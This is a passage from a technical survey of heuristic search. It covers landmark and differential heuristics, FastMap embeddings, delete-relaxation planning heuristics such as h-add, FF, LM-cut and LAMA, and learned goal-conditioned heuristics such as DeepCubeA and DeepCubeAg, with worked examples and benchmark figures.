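A differential heuristic takes the goal as one of its arguments, and it is admissible and consistent whenever the goal is a single state. Goldberg and Harrelson call the pivots landmarks and named their algorithms ALT, for A*, landmarks and the triangle inequality. On a map with one-way streets, the distances to and from a landmark can differ, so their program stores both and uses each only in the direction that gives a valid bound.

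The estimate is exact if one of the two states lies on a shortest path between the other state and a pivot. A pivot at cell 10 therefore gives exact estimates for every pair of cells in the corridor. With a pivot at cell 5, the estimate between cells 3 and 7 is 0 because both are two steps from the pivot, but the trip takes four steps. For this reason, programs place pivots at the edges of a map. In *Memory-Based Heuristics for Explicit State Spaces*, Sturtevant, Felner and colleagues (2009) choose the state farthest from a random state as the first pivot. Each further pivot is the state farthest from its nearest existing pivot.

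With N states and k pivots, the program runs k complete searches and stores kN numbers. An all-pairs table, which stores the distance between every two states, gives a perfect heuristic for every start and goal, but it has N² entries, or about half as many if distances are the same in both directions. For the corridor, the program stores 11 numbers, while an all-pairs table would have 121. On the largest road map that Goldberg and Harrelson used, with 6,687,940 points, sixteen landmarks require 214 million numbers, and an all-pairs table would require about 45 trillion.

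### Results on road maps

Goldberg and Harrelson tested sixteen landmarks on eleven road maps of parts of the United States, the smallest with 267,403 points. For random pairs of points on the largest map, Dijkstra's algorithm scanned about 1,250 points for every point on the shortest path. A* with landmarks scanned about 55, and a version that searches from both ends at once scanned about 25. The average time fell from 2.1 to 0.13 seconds. Using even one landmark gave better results than every method in the study that used none.

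Straight-line distance, the textbook heuristic for route finding, gave almost no help on these maps. It had a noticeable effect only when scaled up, which made it inadmissible. On some maps, the resulting paths were on average more than 10% longer than the shortest path. Even then, it was not competitive with the landmarks.

The landmarks worked because their bounds were close to the true distances. On the map of the San Francisco Bay Area, the bounds averaged 96% of the true distance for random pairs and 89% for short trips. On a random graph with about four million points, they averaged only 28.5% for random pairs. On such graphs, a two-way version of Dijkstra's algorithm did better than any algorithm that used landmarks.

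The method needs little enough memory to run on small devices. In *Computing Point-to-Point Shortest Paths from External Memory*, Goldberg and Werneck ran it on a Pocket PC, a handheld computer, using a North American road network of almost 30 million points. The program kept the map data on a flash card and loaded only the part that the current search visited.

### Results on game maps, a robot arm and the 8-puzzle

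Sturtevant and colleagues measured how quickly a few pivots approach the quality of an all-pairs table. They used a grid map of small rooms with 206,720 states and 640 problems with solution lengths between 256 and 512. The baseline was octile distance, a version of Manhattan distance that allows diagonal moves.

| Stored distances | Entries | Average estimate at the start | States expanded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
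| None (octile distance only) | 0 | 306.8 | 21,686 |
| 10 pivots | 2 million | 370.3 | 3,440 |
| 125 pivots | 26 million | 382.0 | 760 |
| All pairs | 21 billion | 384.6 | about 385 |

The last row assumes that a perfect heuristic leads A* only along the optimal path. With 125 pivots, the program gets within a factor of two of that ideal using about a thousandth of the memory. Running time improves less, because each additional pivot requires another lookup for each state. The speedup peaked at 13-fold with 80 pivots and was 12-fold with 125.

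Sturtevant and colleagues also tried a second way to use the memory, the canonical heuristic. The program chooses many more pivots but stores only the distances between pivots, plus each state's nearest pivot and the distance to it. The estimate is the distance between the two states' nearest pivots, minus each state's distance to its own pivot. With pivots at cells 2 and 8 of the corridor, the estimate from cell 3 to cell 7 is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which is exact. The estimate from cell 1 to cell 9 is also 4, but the true distance is 8. On the room maps, with memory for ten numbers per state, the best canonical heuristic led to 5,472 expansions and the differential heuristic to 3,479. The researchers call both true-distance heuristics because they store distances in the real state space rather than an abstraction.

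One of their experiments has a goal that many states satisfy. A robot arm with three joints must bring its tip to a given position, which it can do with many joint settings. The program looks up all the configurations that put the tip there and searches backward from all of them at once to the arm's present configuration. The search then has a single target state, so the heuristic is valid. On the 101 hardest of 500 problems, four pivots reduced the average search from 1.98 million expansions to 140,000, and the average time from 31.5 seconds to 2.5. The method requires reversible moves and a list of the goal configurations, which here came from a table with 24.5 million entries.

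On the 8-puzzle, the results were much weaker. Searches with Manhattan distance alone took about 3,000 nodes. Ten pivots reduced this to 2,570, and even 200 pivots, which require storing 36 million numbers, reduced it to 833. Solutions average 22 moves, which is short for a puzzle with so many states. Most states are therefore probably at similar distances from any given pivot, which makes the differences between those distances small. Goldberg and Harrelson's landmarks may have worked poorly on random graphs for the same reason.

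Felner and colleagues made a similar point mathematically for canonical heuristics. Suppose the number of states grows exponentially with distance, the farthest state is D steps away, and there are about √N pivots for N states. Each pivot then covers about √N states, the farthest of which are about D/2 steps from it. The heuristic subtracts two such distances from a number that is at most about D, so its estimate is close to zero. On a flat map, the number of states grows only with the square of the distance, and the farthest states are about the fourth root of N steps from their pivot. For the room map, that is about 21 steps, on paths that are hundreds of steps long.

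### Distance embeddings

A distance embedding assigns coordinates to every state and uses the distance between two states' coordinates as the heuristic. *The FastMap Algorithm for Shortest Path Computations* (2017) introduced a fast way to compute the coordinates for graphs whose edges have the same length in both directions. The construction below follows *Efficient Fastest-Path Computations in Road Maps* (2018).

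1. Find two states a and b that are very far apart.
2. Give every state v the coordinate f₁(v) = ½(d(a, v) − d(b, v)).
3. Shorten every edge by the difference between the coordinates of its two ends.
4. Repeat the procedure on the shortened graph to get a second coordinate, and so on up to k coordinates.
5. Use the sum of the coordinate differences, |f₁(s) − f₁(g)| + … + |fₖ(s) − fₖ(g)|, as h(s, g).

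In the corridor, a and b are cells 0 and 10, and the first coordinate of cell v is ½(v − (10 − v)) = v − 5. The difference between two cells' first coordinates is the exact distance between them. Every edge shrinks from 1 to 0, so a second coordinate would add nothing.

A differential heuristic takes the largest of its k bounds, because adding them could count the same stretch of road several times. FastMap can add its bounds because each round uses only the length that earlier rounds have not counted. Additive pattern databases avoid double counting in a similar way, by counting each move in only one table. The 2017 paper reports that on grid maps A* was at least as fast with FastMap as with a differential heuristic of the same size, and that the two have complementary strengths, so combining them can help. FastMap's preprocessing takes time nearly proportional to the size of the graph.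 *Revisiting FastMap* (2025) still lists A* with this heuristic among the best methods for shortest paths.

### State spaces too large to list

Pivots and embeddings both require at least one stored number for every state and a search that visits every state. This is manageable for thirty million road points, but for the Rubik's Cube, a single pivot at one byte per state would take up 43 million terabytes.

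Sturtevant and colleagues suggest using true-distance heuristics in a smaller, abstract space when the full one does not fit in memory. An old pattern database can serve as such a table because it stores the distance from every abstract state to the old abstract goal, which acts as a pivot. If moves are reversible, |h(s) − h(g)| is a lower bound on the abstract distance between s and a new goal state g, and so also on the real distance. This bound works for every full goal state and does not need the symmetries that renaming requires. But the estimate loses accuracy from both the abstraction and the pivot, and pivots perform poorly on puzzles.

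In planning, the state space also changes from one instance to the next. Blocksworld has 22 states with three blocks, 125 with four, and about 105 million with ten. A table of distances for the three-block instance has no entry for any state with a fourth block, so a planner that relies on such tables needs a new one whenever the set of objects changes, even if the goal is still on(b1, b2).

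## Heuristics computed afresh from each task's description

A planner can calculate an estimate from the task's own description instead of looking up a stored distance. It reads the actions and the goal, simplifies the task, and uses the approximate distance from s to the goal in the simplified task as h(s). It needs no table, so it can start on a new goal or an instance with a fourth block straight away. A heuristic generator is a procedure that takes a task, including its goal, and returns a heuristic for it. Edelkamp's program is a heuristic generator that does most of its computation before the search begins, whereas the generators described here do most of theirs during the search, usually once for every state.

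### The delete relaxation

Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System* (first published in 2001), describe an action a by three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts add(a) that it makes true, and the facts del(a) that it makes false. The delete relaxation changes the task only by emptying del(a) for every action. Facts in the relaxed task therefore stay true once they become true, so a truck that drives from A to B is then in both places.

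Every real plan also works in the relaxed task, because preconditions only require facts to be true, so extra true facts cannot block an action. The lowest-cost relaxed plan therefore never costs more than the lowest-cost real plan, which makes its cost an admissible heuristic. But computing this cost is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Planning as heuristic search*, Bonet and Geffner (2001) trace the difficulty to set covering. If each action makes a set of several goal facts true, finding the shortest relaxed plan means finding the smallest collection of these sets that covers all the goal facts.

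Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP therefore estimates a cost c(p) for each fact p separately. With actions that cost 1,

c(p) = 0 if p is true in s, and otherwise

c(p) = the smallest 1 + c(pre(a)) over all actions a that add p.

The program starts with 0 for the facts in s and infinity for all others, and applies the second line until no value changes. It also needs a rule for the cost of a set of facts, such as the preconditions of an action. The rule can take the largest cost in the set or add the costs up, and the two choices give two heuristics:

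h-max(s) = c(G), where the cost of a set is its largest member's cost;

h-add(s) = c(G), where the cost of a set is the sum of its members' costs.

H-max is admissible because achieving several facts is at least as hard as achieving the hardest of them. H-add can overestimate because one action may help achieve several facts.

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF (Fast-Forward) builds an actual relaxed plan and counts its actions:

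1. Start with layer 0, the facts that are true in s.
2. Form the next layer by adding every fact that some action can now make true. Stop at the first layer m that contains the whole goal.
3. Work backward from layer m. For each goal fact that is not in layer 0, choose an action that adds it at the layer where it first appears, preferring actions whose preconditions appear early. Those preconditions become new goals.
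4. If Oᵢ is the set of actions chosen between layers i and i + 1, return h-FF(s) = |O₀| + |O₁| + … + |Oₘ₋₁|.

The backward pass never has to undo a choice, because in the relaxed task no action interferes with another. The whole computation takes polynomial time. The relaxed plan is not always the shortest one, so h-FF isn't admissible either. Its value can also depend on how the program breaks ties. The implementation in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) sometimes finds a relaxed plan of a different length than the original FF does.

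### One delivery task with three goals

Three locations A, B and C lie in a line, with a truck at A and a package at B. The truck can drive to a neighbouring location and load or unload the package, and each action costs 1. The figures below are hand calculations.

Suppose the goal is "package at C". The truck reaches B at cost 1 and C at cost 2. Loading the package requires the truck at B, so "package in truck" also costs 2. Unloading at C has two preconditions, "truck at C" and "package in truck", which each cost 2. H-max takes the maximum of these costs and gives 1 + 2 = 3. H-add takes their sum and gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which counts the drive from A to B twice. FF's relaxed plan is to drive to B, load the package, drive to C and unload it, which gives the exact cost of 4.

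| Goal | h-max | h-add | h-FF | True cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package at C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Truck at C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Package at C and truck at A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

For the third goal, the truck has to return to A after the delivery, which takes two more drives. All three heuristics miss this because "truck at A" is true at the start and, in the relaxed task, stays true when the truck leaves. The only relevant effect that the relaxation ignores is that driving from A to B makes "truck at A" false.

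The error can mislead a greedy policy. With the package loaded at B, the truck can drive on to C, which leaves three actions, or back to A, which leaves five. FF gives both states the value 3, because its relaxed plan from C contains the unloading and two drives back to A, and its relaxed plan from A contains two drives to C and the unloading. A policy that always breaks this tie in favour of A will shuttle between A and B forever.

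With ten packages at B instead of one, all bound for C, the true cost and FF's estimate are both 22. H-add rises to 50, while h-max stays at 3 because it uses only the estimate for the hardest package. Bonet and Geffner saw how this affects search in Gripper, where a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. Their planners solved all ten test instances with h-add, but with h-max the search time grew exponentially with the number of balls.

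A generator can also recognize some states from which the goal is unreachable. If the goal never appears in any layer, no relaxed plan exists, so no real plan exists either. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) assigns such a state the value infinity, and the search discards it. Unlike an infinite entry stored for an earlier goal, this value never rules out a state from which the current goal is reachable.

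### Landmarks

A fact landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for the task. The goal "package at C" has six: the truck at A, at B and at C, and the package at B, in the truck and at C. Two are true at the start, so the estimated remaining cost is the number left to achieve, 4. A landmark can also be a choice between facts. With two trucks, a plan can use either one, but every plan must make "package in truck 1 or package in truck 2" true at some point.

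Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is at least as hard as planning, so planners use only the landmarks they can find quickly, typically by working backward from the goal through the actions' preconditions. The landmark count also depends on the path, so the same state can get different counts if two paths to it achieved different landmarks.

LM-cut, which Helmert and Domshlak introduced in 2009, computes an admissible estimate from action landmarks, which are sets of actions of which every relaxed plan must contain at least one. In each round, it uses h-max to find a landmark, adds the cost of the landmark's cheapest action to the estimate, and subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the landmark. It repeats this until h-max is 0. No cost is counted twice, so the estimate cannot exceed the cost of the best relaxed plan. For "package at C", the rounds find the unloading,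 the two drives and the loading one at a time, and LM-cut gives 4. It also gives 4 for "package at C and truck at A", because it uses the same relaxation as FF.

*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes LAMA, a planner that combines landmarks with a variant of the FF heuristic. LAMA won the 2008 planning competition's track for plans that need not be optimal, and it is still the usual baseline for learned methods. It computes both heuristic values for each state it expands and keeps a separate open list for each heuristic instead of merging the values into one number. It takes states from the lists in turn, so the search can make progress with one heuristic where the other is uninformative.

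LAMA also uses the heuristics to suggest actions. FF's relaxed plan shows which actions look useful now, and the landmarks show which facts should come next. States reached by these preferred actions also go into two additional lists. Whenever the search finds a state with a new best value, LAMA raises the priority of these two lists so that roughly the next thousand states come from them. To save time, LAMA evaluates a state only when expanding it, and ranks it by its parent's value until then.

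LAMA first runs greedy best-first search to find a plan of any cost, then runs weighted A* with smaller and smaller weights, starting again from the initial state each time. It restarts because the open list left over from the previous search mostly contains states near the goal that search found, so continuing from there would improve the end of the plan more than its beginning. In a small grid example by Richter and Westphal, the first search finds a path of cost 6. Continuing with a lower weight finds another path of cost 6, whereas restarting finds the optimal path, of cost 5.

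Richter and Westphal also tested the parts separately on the 2008 competition tasks, whose actions had different costs. To their surprise, the FF heuristic did significantly worse when it took these costs into account than when it treated all actions alike. Landmarks made up for much of the loss by substantially increasing the number of tasks solved, though they had brought only a moderate gain when action costs were equal.

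A planner has to find landmarks again for each instance. *Revisiting Landmarks* (Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt, 2025) gives the example of a truck delivering packages on a grid. If the target moves to another cell, half of the listed landmarks no longer hold, and if the next instance has a package with a different name, the old package's landmarks don't apply. The paper's program learns landmarks that name no objects, such as "the truck is carrying a package", from plans for a few small instances. It arranges them in a graph that can contain a loop, in which the truck goes to a package, picks it up, goes to the target and drops it. The program computes how many times the loop must run from the initial state of a new instance.

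The learned graphs also helped on larger instances of the same domain. Hanou and colleagues report a significant improvement over their baseline where the program found a loop. They combine the landmark count with another heuristic because the landmarks mark the main stages of a plan but give little guidance within a stage.

### The cost per state

HSP and its successor HSP2 compute h-add from scratch in every new state, which takes over 80% of their running time. On the 15-puzzle, Bonet and Geffner's planners generated fewer than a thousand states per second, while a specialized solver generated several hundred thousand per second on the larger 24-puzzle. The 15-puzzle has 256 facts about the positions of the tiles and the blank, and 720 actions that slide a particular tile between two particular cells. Computing h-add may involve all of them, whereas a pattern database needs only a few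 memory lookups.

Korf's program took an hour to build its Rubik's Cube tables. In that time, a planner that evaluates a thousand states per second could evaluate 3.6 million, so it would finish any search that needs fewer states before the tables were ready. But Korf's searches averaged 353 billion nodes, which would take the planner over eleven years even if its generated heuristic were as accurate as his tables.

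The slow heuristic calculation is worthwhile for many planning tasks. In the first round of the 1998 planning competition, HSP solved 82 of 140 problems, while its three competitors solved 63, 63 and 64. HSP was often slower on the problems it solved, and its plans were sometimes longer.

To avoid the repeated calculation, Bonet and Geffner developed another planner, HSPr, which computes the fact costs once, from the initial state, and then searches backward from the goal. A state in this search is a set of facts still to achieve, and the planner estimates its distance from the initial state by adding up their stored costs. In the delivery task, the stored costs include 1 for "truck at B", 2 for "truck at C" and 5 for "package at C". These costs don't depend on the goal, so HSPr could reuse them for a new goal with the same initial state. A pattern database, by contrast, can be reused for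 a new initial state with the same goal.

HSPr generates states six to seven times as fast as the forward planners, but the extra speed brought no benefit in many domains, and HSPr did worse in several. Its backward search produces sets of facts that can never be true together, such as two blocks both resting directly on a third. HSPr detects only some of these sets and wastes effort on the rest.

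### When searching a simpler problem costs too much

A program could also get its heuristic by using search to solve a simplified problem exactly. In the 8-puzzle, a tile can slide only into a cell that is adjacent and empty. If the program drops the requirement that the cell be empty, the tiles no longer block each other, and the length of the shortest solution is exactly the Manhattan distance. A program without the formula could still find this number by blind search, which uses no heuristic.

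In *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates for the A\* Algorithm* (1983, journal version 1984), Valtorta proved that computing h by blind search in a simplified problem never saves any expansions overall if that problem keeps all states and moves of the original, even if it adds some. A* and the searches that compute h together expand at least every state that Dijkstra's algorithm would expand in the original problem.

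To prove this, let C be the cost of an optimal solution, and let n be a state that A* does not expand and whose distance from the start is less than C. Let m be the first unexpanded state on a cheapest path from the start to n. A* does not expand m because g(m) + h(m) is at least C. The distance from m to n is less than C − g(m), and therefore less than h(m). To compute h(m), the blind search had to expand every state whose distance from m is less than h(m). The additional moves cannot increase the distance from m to n, so that search expanded n.

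The corridor is the simplest example of this effect, with a "simplified" problem identical to the original. For an agent in cell 4 with goal 10, the blind search that computes h(4) = 6 expands all ten cells other than the goal. Solving the task without a heuristic takes the same amount of work, and A* still needs six more expansions after the heuristic is computed.

Valtorta's measure counts an expansion in the simplified problem as equal to one in the original, which he calls a remarkable shortcoming. The theorem also covers only one start and one goal at a time, so a table reused for many starts could still save work.

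Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992), in *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates for the A\* Algorithm*, proved that guiding the search of the simplified problem with a heuristic from a still simpler one does not get around the theorem. Apart from ties, A* expands no more states if it uses the simplest problem's heuristic directly in the original search. They conclude that a simplified problem is useful only if it comes with an efficient way to solve it.

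Manhattan distance has its formula, and h-add and FF have their polynomial procedures. (The delete relaxation changes which state an action leads to instead of just adding moves, so it does not strictly fall under either theorem, but an exhaustive search of the relaxed task in every state would be just as impractical.)

The theorem does not rule out savings from abstractions that merge states, such as those behind pattern databases. *Hierarchical A\** (Holte, Perez and colleagues, 1996) generalized the theorem to any abstraction φ. For every state s that blind search must expand, the program expands either s itself or its abstract counterpart φ(s). If φ only adds moves, φ(s) is the same as s, and the program saves nothing. If φ merges many states into one, a single abstract expansion can replace many. Suppose that an agent must go from the bottom left corner of an N × N grid to the bottom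 right. Blind search expands a number of states proportional to N². If the abstraction ignores the vertical coordinate, the abstract search expands about N states and gives perfect estimates along the bottom row, so the total number of expansions is proportional to N.

In practice, the savings were hard to obtain. Holte and colleagues tested 200 problems in each of eight small state spaces. Their first version repeated so many abstract searches that it did worse than blind search in all eight. In the Towers of Hanoi with seven disks, it expanded 18,829 states per problem, compared with 1,069 for blind search. The improved version stores distances and paths from earlier abstract searches and reuses them until the goal changes. It beat blind search in five of the eight spaces. With coarser abstractions, it beat blind search in all eight, expanding 1% to 32% fewer states, but the running times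 were about the same.

### The heuristic and its generator

In symbols, a heuristic generator Γ takes a task with actions A and goal G and returns a function from states to estimated costs:

Γ(A, G) = h, where h(s) estimates h*(s, G).

The function h is specific to its goal even when Γ accepts every goal. In the delivery task, the FF heuristic for "package at C" is 0 when the package and the truck are both at C. If the goal changes to "package at C and truck at A", that function still returns 0, but the true cost is 2. Applying the same FF code to the new task yields a different function, which returns 2.

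A heuristic is admissible for a particular goal, so a generator is admissible if every heuristic it returns is admissible for its task's goal. H-max, LM-cut and Edelkamp's procedure, when it uses the largest table value, are admissible generators, but h-add and FF are not.

If the actions stay fixed, Γ(A, G)(s) depends only on s and G, so it is a goal-conditioned heuristic h(s, G). A differential heuristic is also goal-conditioned, but its stored distances are specific to one map. The generators in this section take the actions as input too, so the same code works for trucks, blocks and puzzles.

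However, these heuristics require a description of the actions and the goal that can be broken into parts. In Agostinelli's chemical synthesis example, A* can use the program that checks a molecule as its goal test, but h-add and FF cannot be computed from that program because they need a list of goal facts and the actions that add them.

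## Networks trained for one goal and networks that take the goal as input

A neural network can supply a heuristic even when a planner has no list of facts and actions. Training one requires only a way to apply actions to states and a test for the goal. The network may be specific to one goal, like a pattern database but with weights instead of table entries, or it may take the goal as a second input.

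### DeepCubeA

*Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepCubeA, a system that trains a network for a single goal, the solved Cube. Training starts from the solved Cube because random moves from a scrambled one almost never solve it, which would leave the program with almost no successes to learn from.

1. Take the solved Cube and make k random moves, with k chosen evenly between 1 and a maximum K. The result is a training state s.
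2. Apply each of the twelve quarter turns to s and let the network estimate the cost from each resulting state. The target for s is 1 plus the smallest of these estimates. The solved state always counts as 0.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between h(s) and the target.
4. Repeat with new states. An older copy of the network computes the targets, and the program replaces it with the current network from time to time.

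Steps 2 and 3 approximate value iteration. Suppose a table stores the values for the corridor with goal 10, and every value starts at 0. The first round of updates sets every cell except the goal to 1. The second raises every cell at least two steps from the goal to 2, and after ten rounds all the values are exact.

The Cube has too many states for this, so the network has to generalize to most of them from the few it has seen. Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues (2021) report in *A\* Search Without Expansions* that training took about 3.5 days, with 1.2 million updates of 10,000 states each and K = 30. That makes 12 billion training states, or at most one for every 3.6 billion states of the Cube.

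DeepCubeA then runs weighted A* with the network as its heuristic. It expands up to 10,000 of the best open states at once, because a graphics processor can evaluate all their successors in parallel.

On 1,000 thoroughly scrambled Cubes, DeepCubeA solved every instance. It found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them, and its solutions were two moves too long for 36.4% and four moves too long for 3.3%. (A half turn counts as two moves here, so the lengths are not comparable with Korf's. The excess is always even because every quarter turn changes an even arrangement of the corners into an odd one or the reverse.)

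The search contributed a good deal to these results. In their supplement, Agostinelli and colleagues compare different search settings for the same network. Greedy best-first search, which ignores path cost and here expanded one state at a time, found solutions averaging 59.3 moves after generating about 7,000 nodes. A search that gave path cost a weight of 0.6 and expanded 10,000 states at a time found solutions averaging 21.4 moves after generating 5.6 million nodes. Greedy search with the network's estimates still reaches the goal, but local errors in those estimates make its solutions nearly three times as long.

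Testing only on random states can also miss a weakness. On the 15-puzzle, DeepCubeA found a shortest solution for 99.4% of random states, but for only three of the 17 states farthest from the goal.

### The price of a new goal

A network trained for a previous goal can slow or mislead a search, just as an outdated table can. A new goal would therefore ordinarily require days of training, compared with an hour to compute Korf's tables.

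The renaming method makes this unnecessary for full goal states on the Cube, because it works with a network as well as with a table. For partial goals, it is as impractical as it was with tables. For example, 44,089,920 states satisfy the goal of bringing all twelve edge pieces home with the corners anywhere. At DeepCubeA's best speed, about 6 microseconds per estimate, checking them all would take over four minutes for every state the search generates.

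Some networks for classical planning are also restricted to one goal. Ferber and colleagues (2020, 2022) and Bettker and colleagues, who studied how to choose the training states, used one network per state space, with a fixed goal and varied starts. As with a table, training the network saves computation overall only if the planner uses it for many starts with the same goal.

### Hindsight relabelling

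The alternative is to train one network h(s, g) on many goals. *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal, 2024) traces this idea to Schaul and colleagues, who proposed universal value function approximators in 2015. These networks estimate the value of a state and take a goal state as an additional input. The network uses the same weights for every pair of state and goal, so training on some pairs can improve its estimates for others.

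Training still requires examples in which the agent reaches its goal, and an untrained agent rarely does. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with hindsight experience replay, which treats a state the agent did reach as if it had been the goal.

Suppose an agent in the corridor must go from cell 4 to cell 10 but may take only four steps. It visits cells 4, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it fails to reach cell 10. The program then replaces the goal in its record with cell 6, where the agent ended up, and the same trajectory counts as a success.

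| Cell visited | Steps left on the trajectory | True distance to cell 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The number in the first row is too high because the agent made a detour, so a program trained on the steps left would learn some overestimates. With value iteration, the program takes only the cell-goal pairs from the record and computes the targets itself. For goal 6, the value of cell 6 is 0, so cell 5 gets 1. Cell 4 gets 1 plus the smaller of its neighbours' values, for a total of 2 once those values have settled.

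The relabelled record contains no information about cell 10. The network's estimates for goal 10 will be right if it learns the general pattern, |s − g|, but not if it only memorizes the pairs it has seen. According to Agostinelli and colleagues, networks trained with hindsight relabelling have generalized to unseen goal states in tasks such as moving objects. However, the method as they describe it requires a complete goal state, and planning goals are usually partial.

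### Training on partial goals

DeepCubeAg extends DeepCubeA to goals that are sets of facts. To produce a training example, the program starts from a random state s, makes a random number of random moves, and lists the facts true in the final state. It then deletes some of these facts at random, and the rest become the goal G. In Blocksworld, the moves might leave b1 on b2, and b2 and b3 on the table. Deleting every fact except on(b1, b2) leaves the goal from the three-block instance.

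Every such goal is reachable from s, because the walk has just reached it. The length of the walk again plays no part in the target, which comes from value iteration with G held fixed:

target for h(s, G) = the smallest 1 + h(s', G) over all successors s' of s.

For the Cube, the goal input has 54 positions, one for each sticker. Each position holds one of the six colours or a seventh value that means "unspecified". The rest of the network is much like DeepCubeA's.

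Agostinelli and colleagues first tested the new network on the old goal, the solved puzzle. Both systems solved all the instances.

| Puzzle | DeepCubeA, average length | DeepCubeA, optimal | DeepCubeAg, average length | DeepCubeAg, optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubik's Cube | 21.50 | 60.3% | 22.03 | 35.0% |
| 15-puzzle | 52.03 | 99.4% | 52.02 | 100% |
| 24-puzzle | 89.49 | 97.0% | 90.47 | 55.2% |

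DeepCubeAg, which accepts any goal, thus found solutions as short as DeepCubeA's on the 15-puzzle and about one move longer on the 24-puzzle, though its training for the Cube took 2 million updates, compared with DeepCubeA's 1.2 million. Some of the difference in solution length may be due to the search rather than the network. DeepCubeAg's searches generated about a third as many nodes as DeepCubeA's on the Cube and about a nineteenth as many on the 24-puzzle, and a smaller search has fewer chances to correct the heuristic's errors.

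The second test used 500 random goals for each of the three puzzles, ranging from no specified facts to a complete state. Training can have covered almost none of the possible goals because there are so many. Within 200 seconds per instance, DeepCubeAg solved 99.4% of instances on the Cube, 100% on the 15-puzzle and 99.6% on the 24-puzzle. The Fast Downward planner, running A* with the best of three generated heuristics, solved 33.8%, 89.2% and 26.0%.

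This is good evidence of transfer to new goals, but weaker evidence that the network beats planners. DeepCubeAg had two graphics processors, and the comparison did not include LAMA, whose greedy first search usually finds a plan much sooner than A* does. Many of the random goals must also have been easy, since Fast Downward solved about a third of them on the Cube but none of the instances where the goal was the solved Cube.

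### Goals written as rules

A person who wants a pattern on a Rubik's Cube may not know which stickers go where. Agostinelli and colleagues therefore let the user describe the goal in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. The user writes rules, and a solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of facts that fit the rules. One rule, for example, defines a cross as four edge pieces that show the same colour on a face.

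1. The solver finds an answer set in which the goal holds, and the program removes sticker facts one at a time until it can't remove any more without losing the goal.
2. A* searches for a state that contains the remaining facts, with the network as its heuristic.
3. If the state it finds satisfies the rules, the program returns the path.
4. If A* finds no path, the program bans this set of facts and asks the solver for another.
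5. If A* finds a state that breaks the rules, the program asks for a larger set that contains the old one.

Step 5 is necessary because rules can contain negations. A set of facts that does not mention the corners is compatible with "no corner is in place", but a state containing those facts may still have a corner in place.

The network receives only the facts that the solver returns, never the rules, so the user can define new patterns without retraining it. Agostinelli and colleagues tried four patterns on 100 scrambled Cubes, and the system reached them every time. One was a cross on every face in the colour of the face's centre, which is the goal of solving all the edges. Solutions for it averaged 13.1 moves, compared with 24.4 for the fully solved Cube. The network had evidently learned to estimate the distance to the nearest of the 44 million states that match this pattern, without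 being given a list of them.

All the facts in a set must hold, so a single set can't express alternatives. When a description fits several sets, the solver has to pick one. For another pattern, with a cup shape on four faces, the program went through 42.5 sets on average and searched for over six minutes, compared with about two seconds for the crosses. Agostinelli and colleagues suspect that the failed sets described arrangements that no sequence of moves can produce. Even when the search succeeds, another set might have allowed a shorter path.

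They also tested the system on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent can push boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them. The system arranged the boxes into a larger box from 88% of the starting positions and placed them at the four corners around the agent from 77%. The goal may have been unreachable from the positions where it failed. Training includes no unreachable goals, because every training goal comes from a walk that reached it.

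### DeepXube

Agostinelli's DeepXube package, published in March 2026, makes the goal a standard input. The user writes functions that produce problem instances, choose a legal action, apply it and test whether the goal has been reached. These functions can be ordinary program code, which suits goals such as those in chemical synthesis.

DeepXube generates training instances by walking backward from a goal, as DeepCubeA does, or forward from a start, as DeepCubeAg does. It can begin with walks of at most one step and double the limit whenever the current network solves half of the instances. When hindsight relabelling is on, the program also turns a failed search into a solved instance by taking one of the deepest states in the search tree and generating a new goal from it.

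The package also supports networks that estimate the costs of all actions in a single evaluation, so the search doesn't have to generate every successor. Agostinelli and colleagues had tested this on a version of the Cube with 157 times as many actions as usual, and computation time rose less than fourfold.

Agostinelli gives no benchmark results for DeepXube. He notes that in domains with many dead ends, most random walks may get stuck and leave much of the state space unexplored.

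### Memory, speed and guidance

DeepCubeA's network for the Cube uses 0.06 gigabytes. Agostinelli and colleagues compare this with 4.67 gigabytes for pattern databases of Korf's type and 182 gigabytes for the optimal solver they used to check their solutions. Korf's original pattern databases fitted into 82 megabytes, so the network's size advantage over them is much smaller.

A table lookup takes about 2 microseconds. The network takes about 6 milliseconds to evaluate a single state on an ordinary processor, which is 3,000 times as long. This falls to 6 microseconds per state only when a graphics processor evaluates many states together.

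In return, the network guides the search better. When Agostinelli and colleagues replaced the network in DeepCubeA's search with Korf's tables, the solutions were longer and the search generated more nodes. Each table ignores most of the pieces, while the network estimates the cost of solving the whole Cube. On the 24-puzzle, DeepCubeA took an average of 19 seconds, compared with 4,239 seconds for a search with additive pattern databases, but the slower search guarantees optimal solutions.

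Futuhi and Sturtevant compared the two approaches more closely, using small networks trained to reproduce pattern databases for the Cube and compressed versions of the tables. The network and the compressed table had about the same amount of memory, between 2 and 4 megabytes. The usual way to compress a table is to group its entries and keep only the lowest value in each group, which preserves admissibility but weakens the heuristic.

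They also changed the training objective to discourage overestimates. Their network assigns a probability p(k) to each possible value k. If the true value is h*, the main part of the loss is

−log of the sum of (k/h*)^β · p(k) over all k from 1 to h*.

With β = 1 and a true value of 8, probability assigned to 8 gets a weight of 1, probability assigned to 4 gets a weight of 1/2, and probability assigned to 9 gets a weight of 0. An ordinary classification loss would treat 7 and 9 as equally wrong.

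| Pieces in the table | Average value, full table | Compressed table | Network | Network's overestimates | Overestimates with ordinary loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 6.84 | 8.76 | 0.00003% | 0.2% |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 6.68 | 6.92 | 0.009% | 9% |
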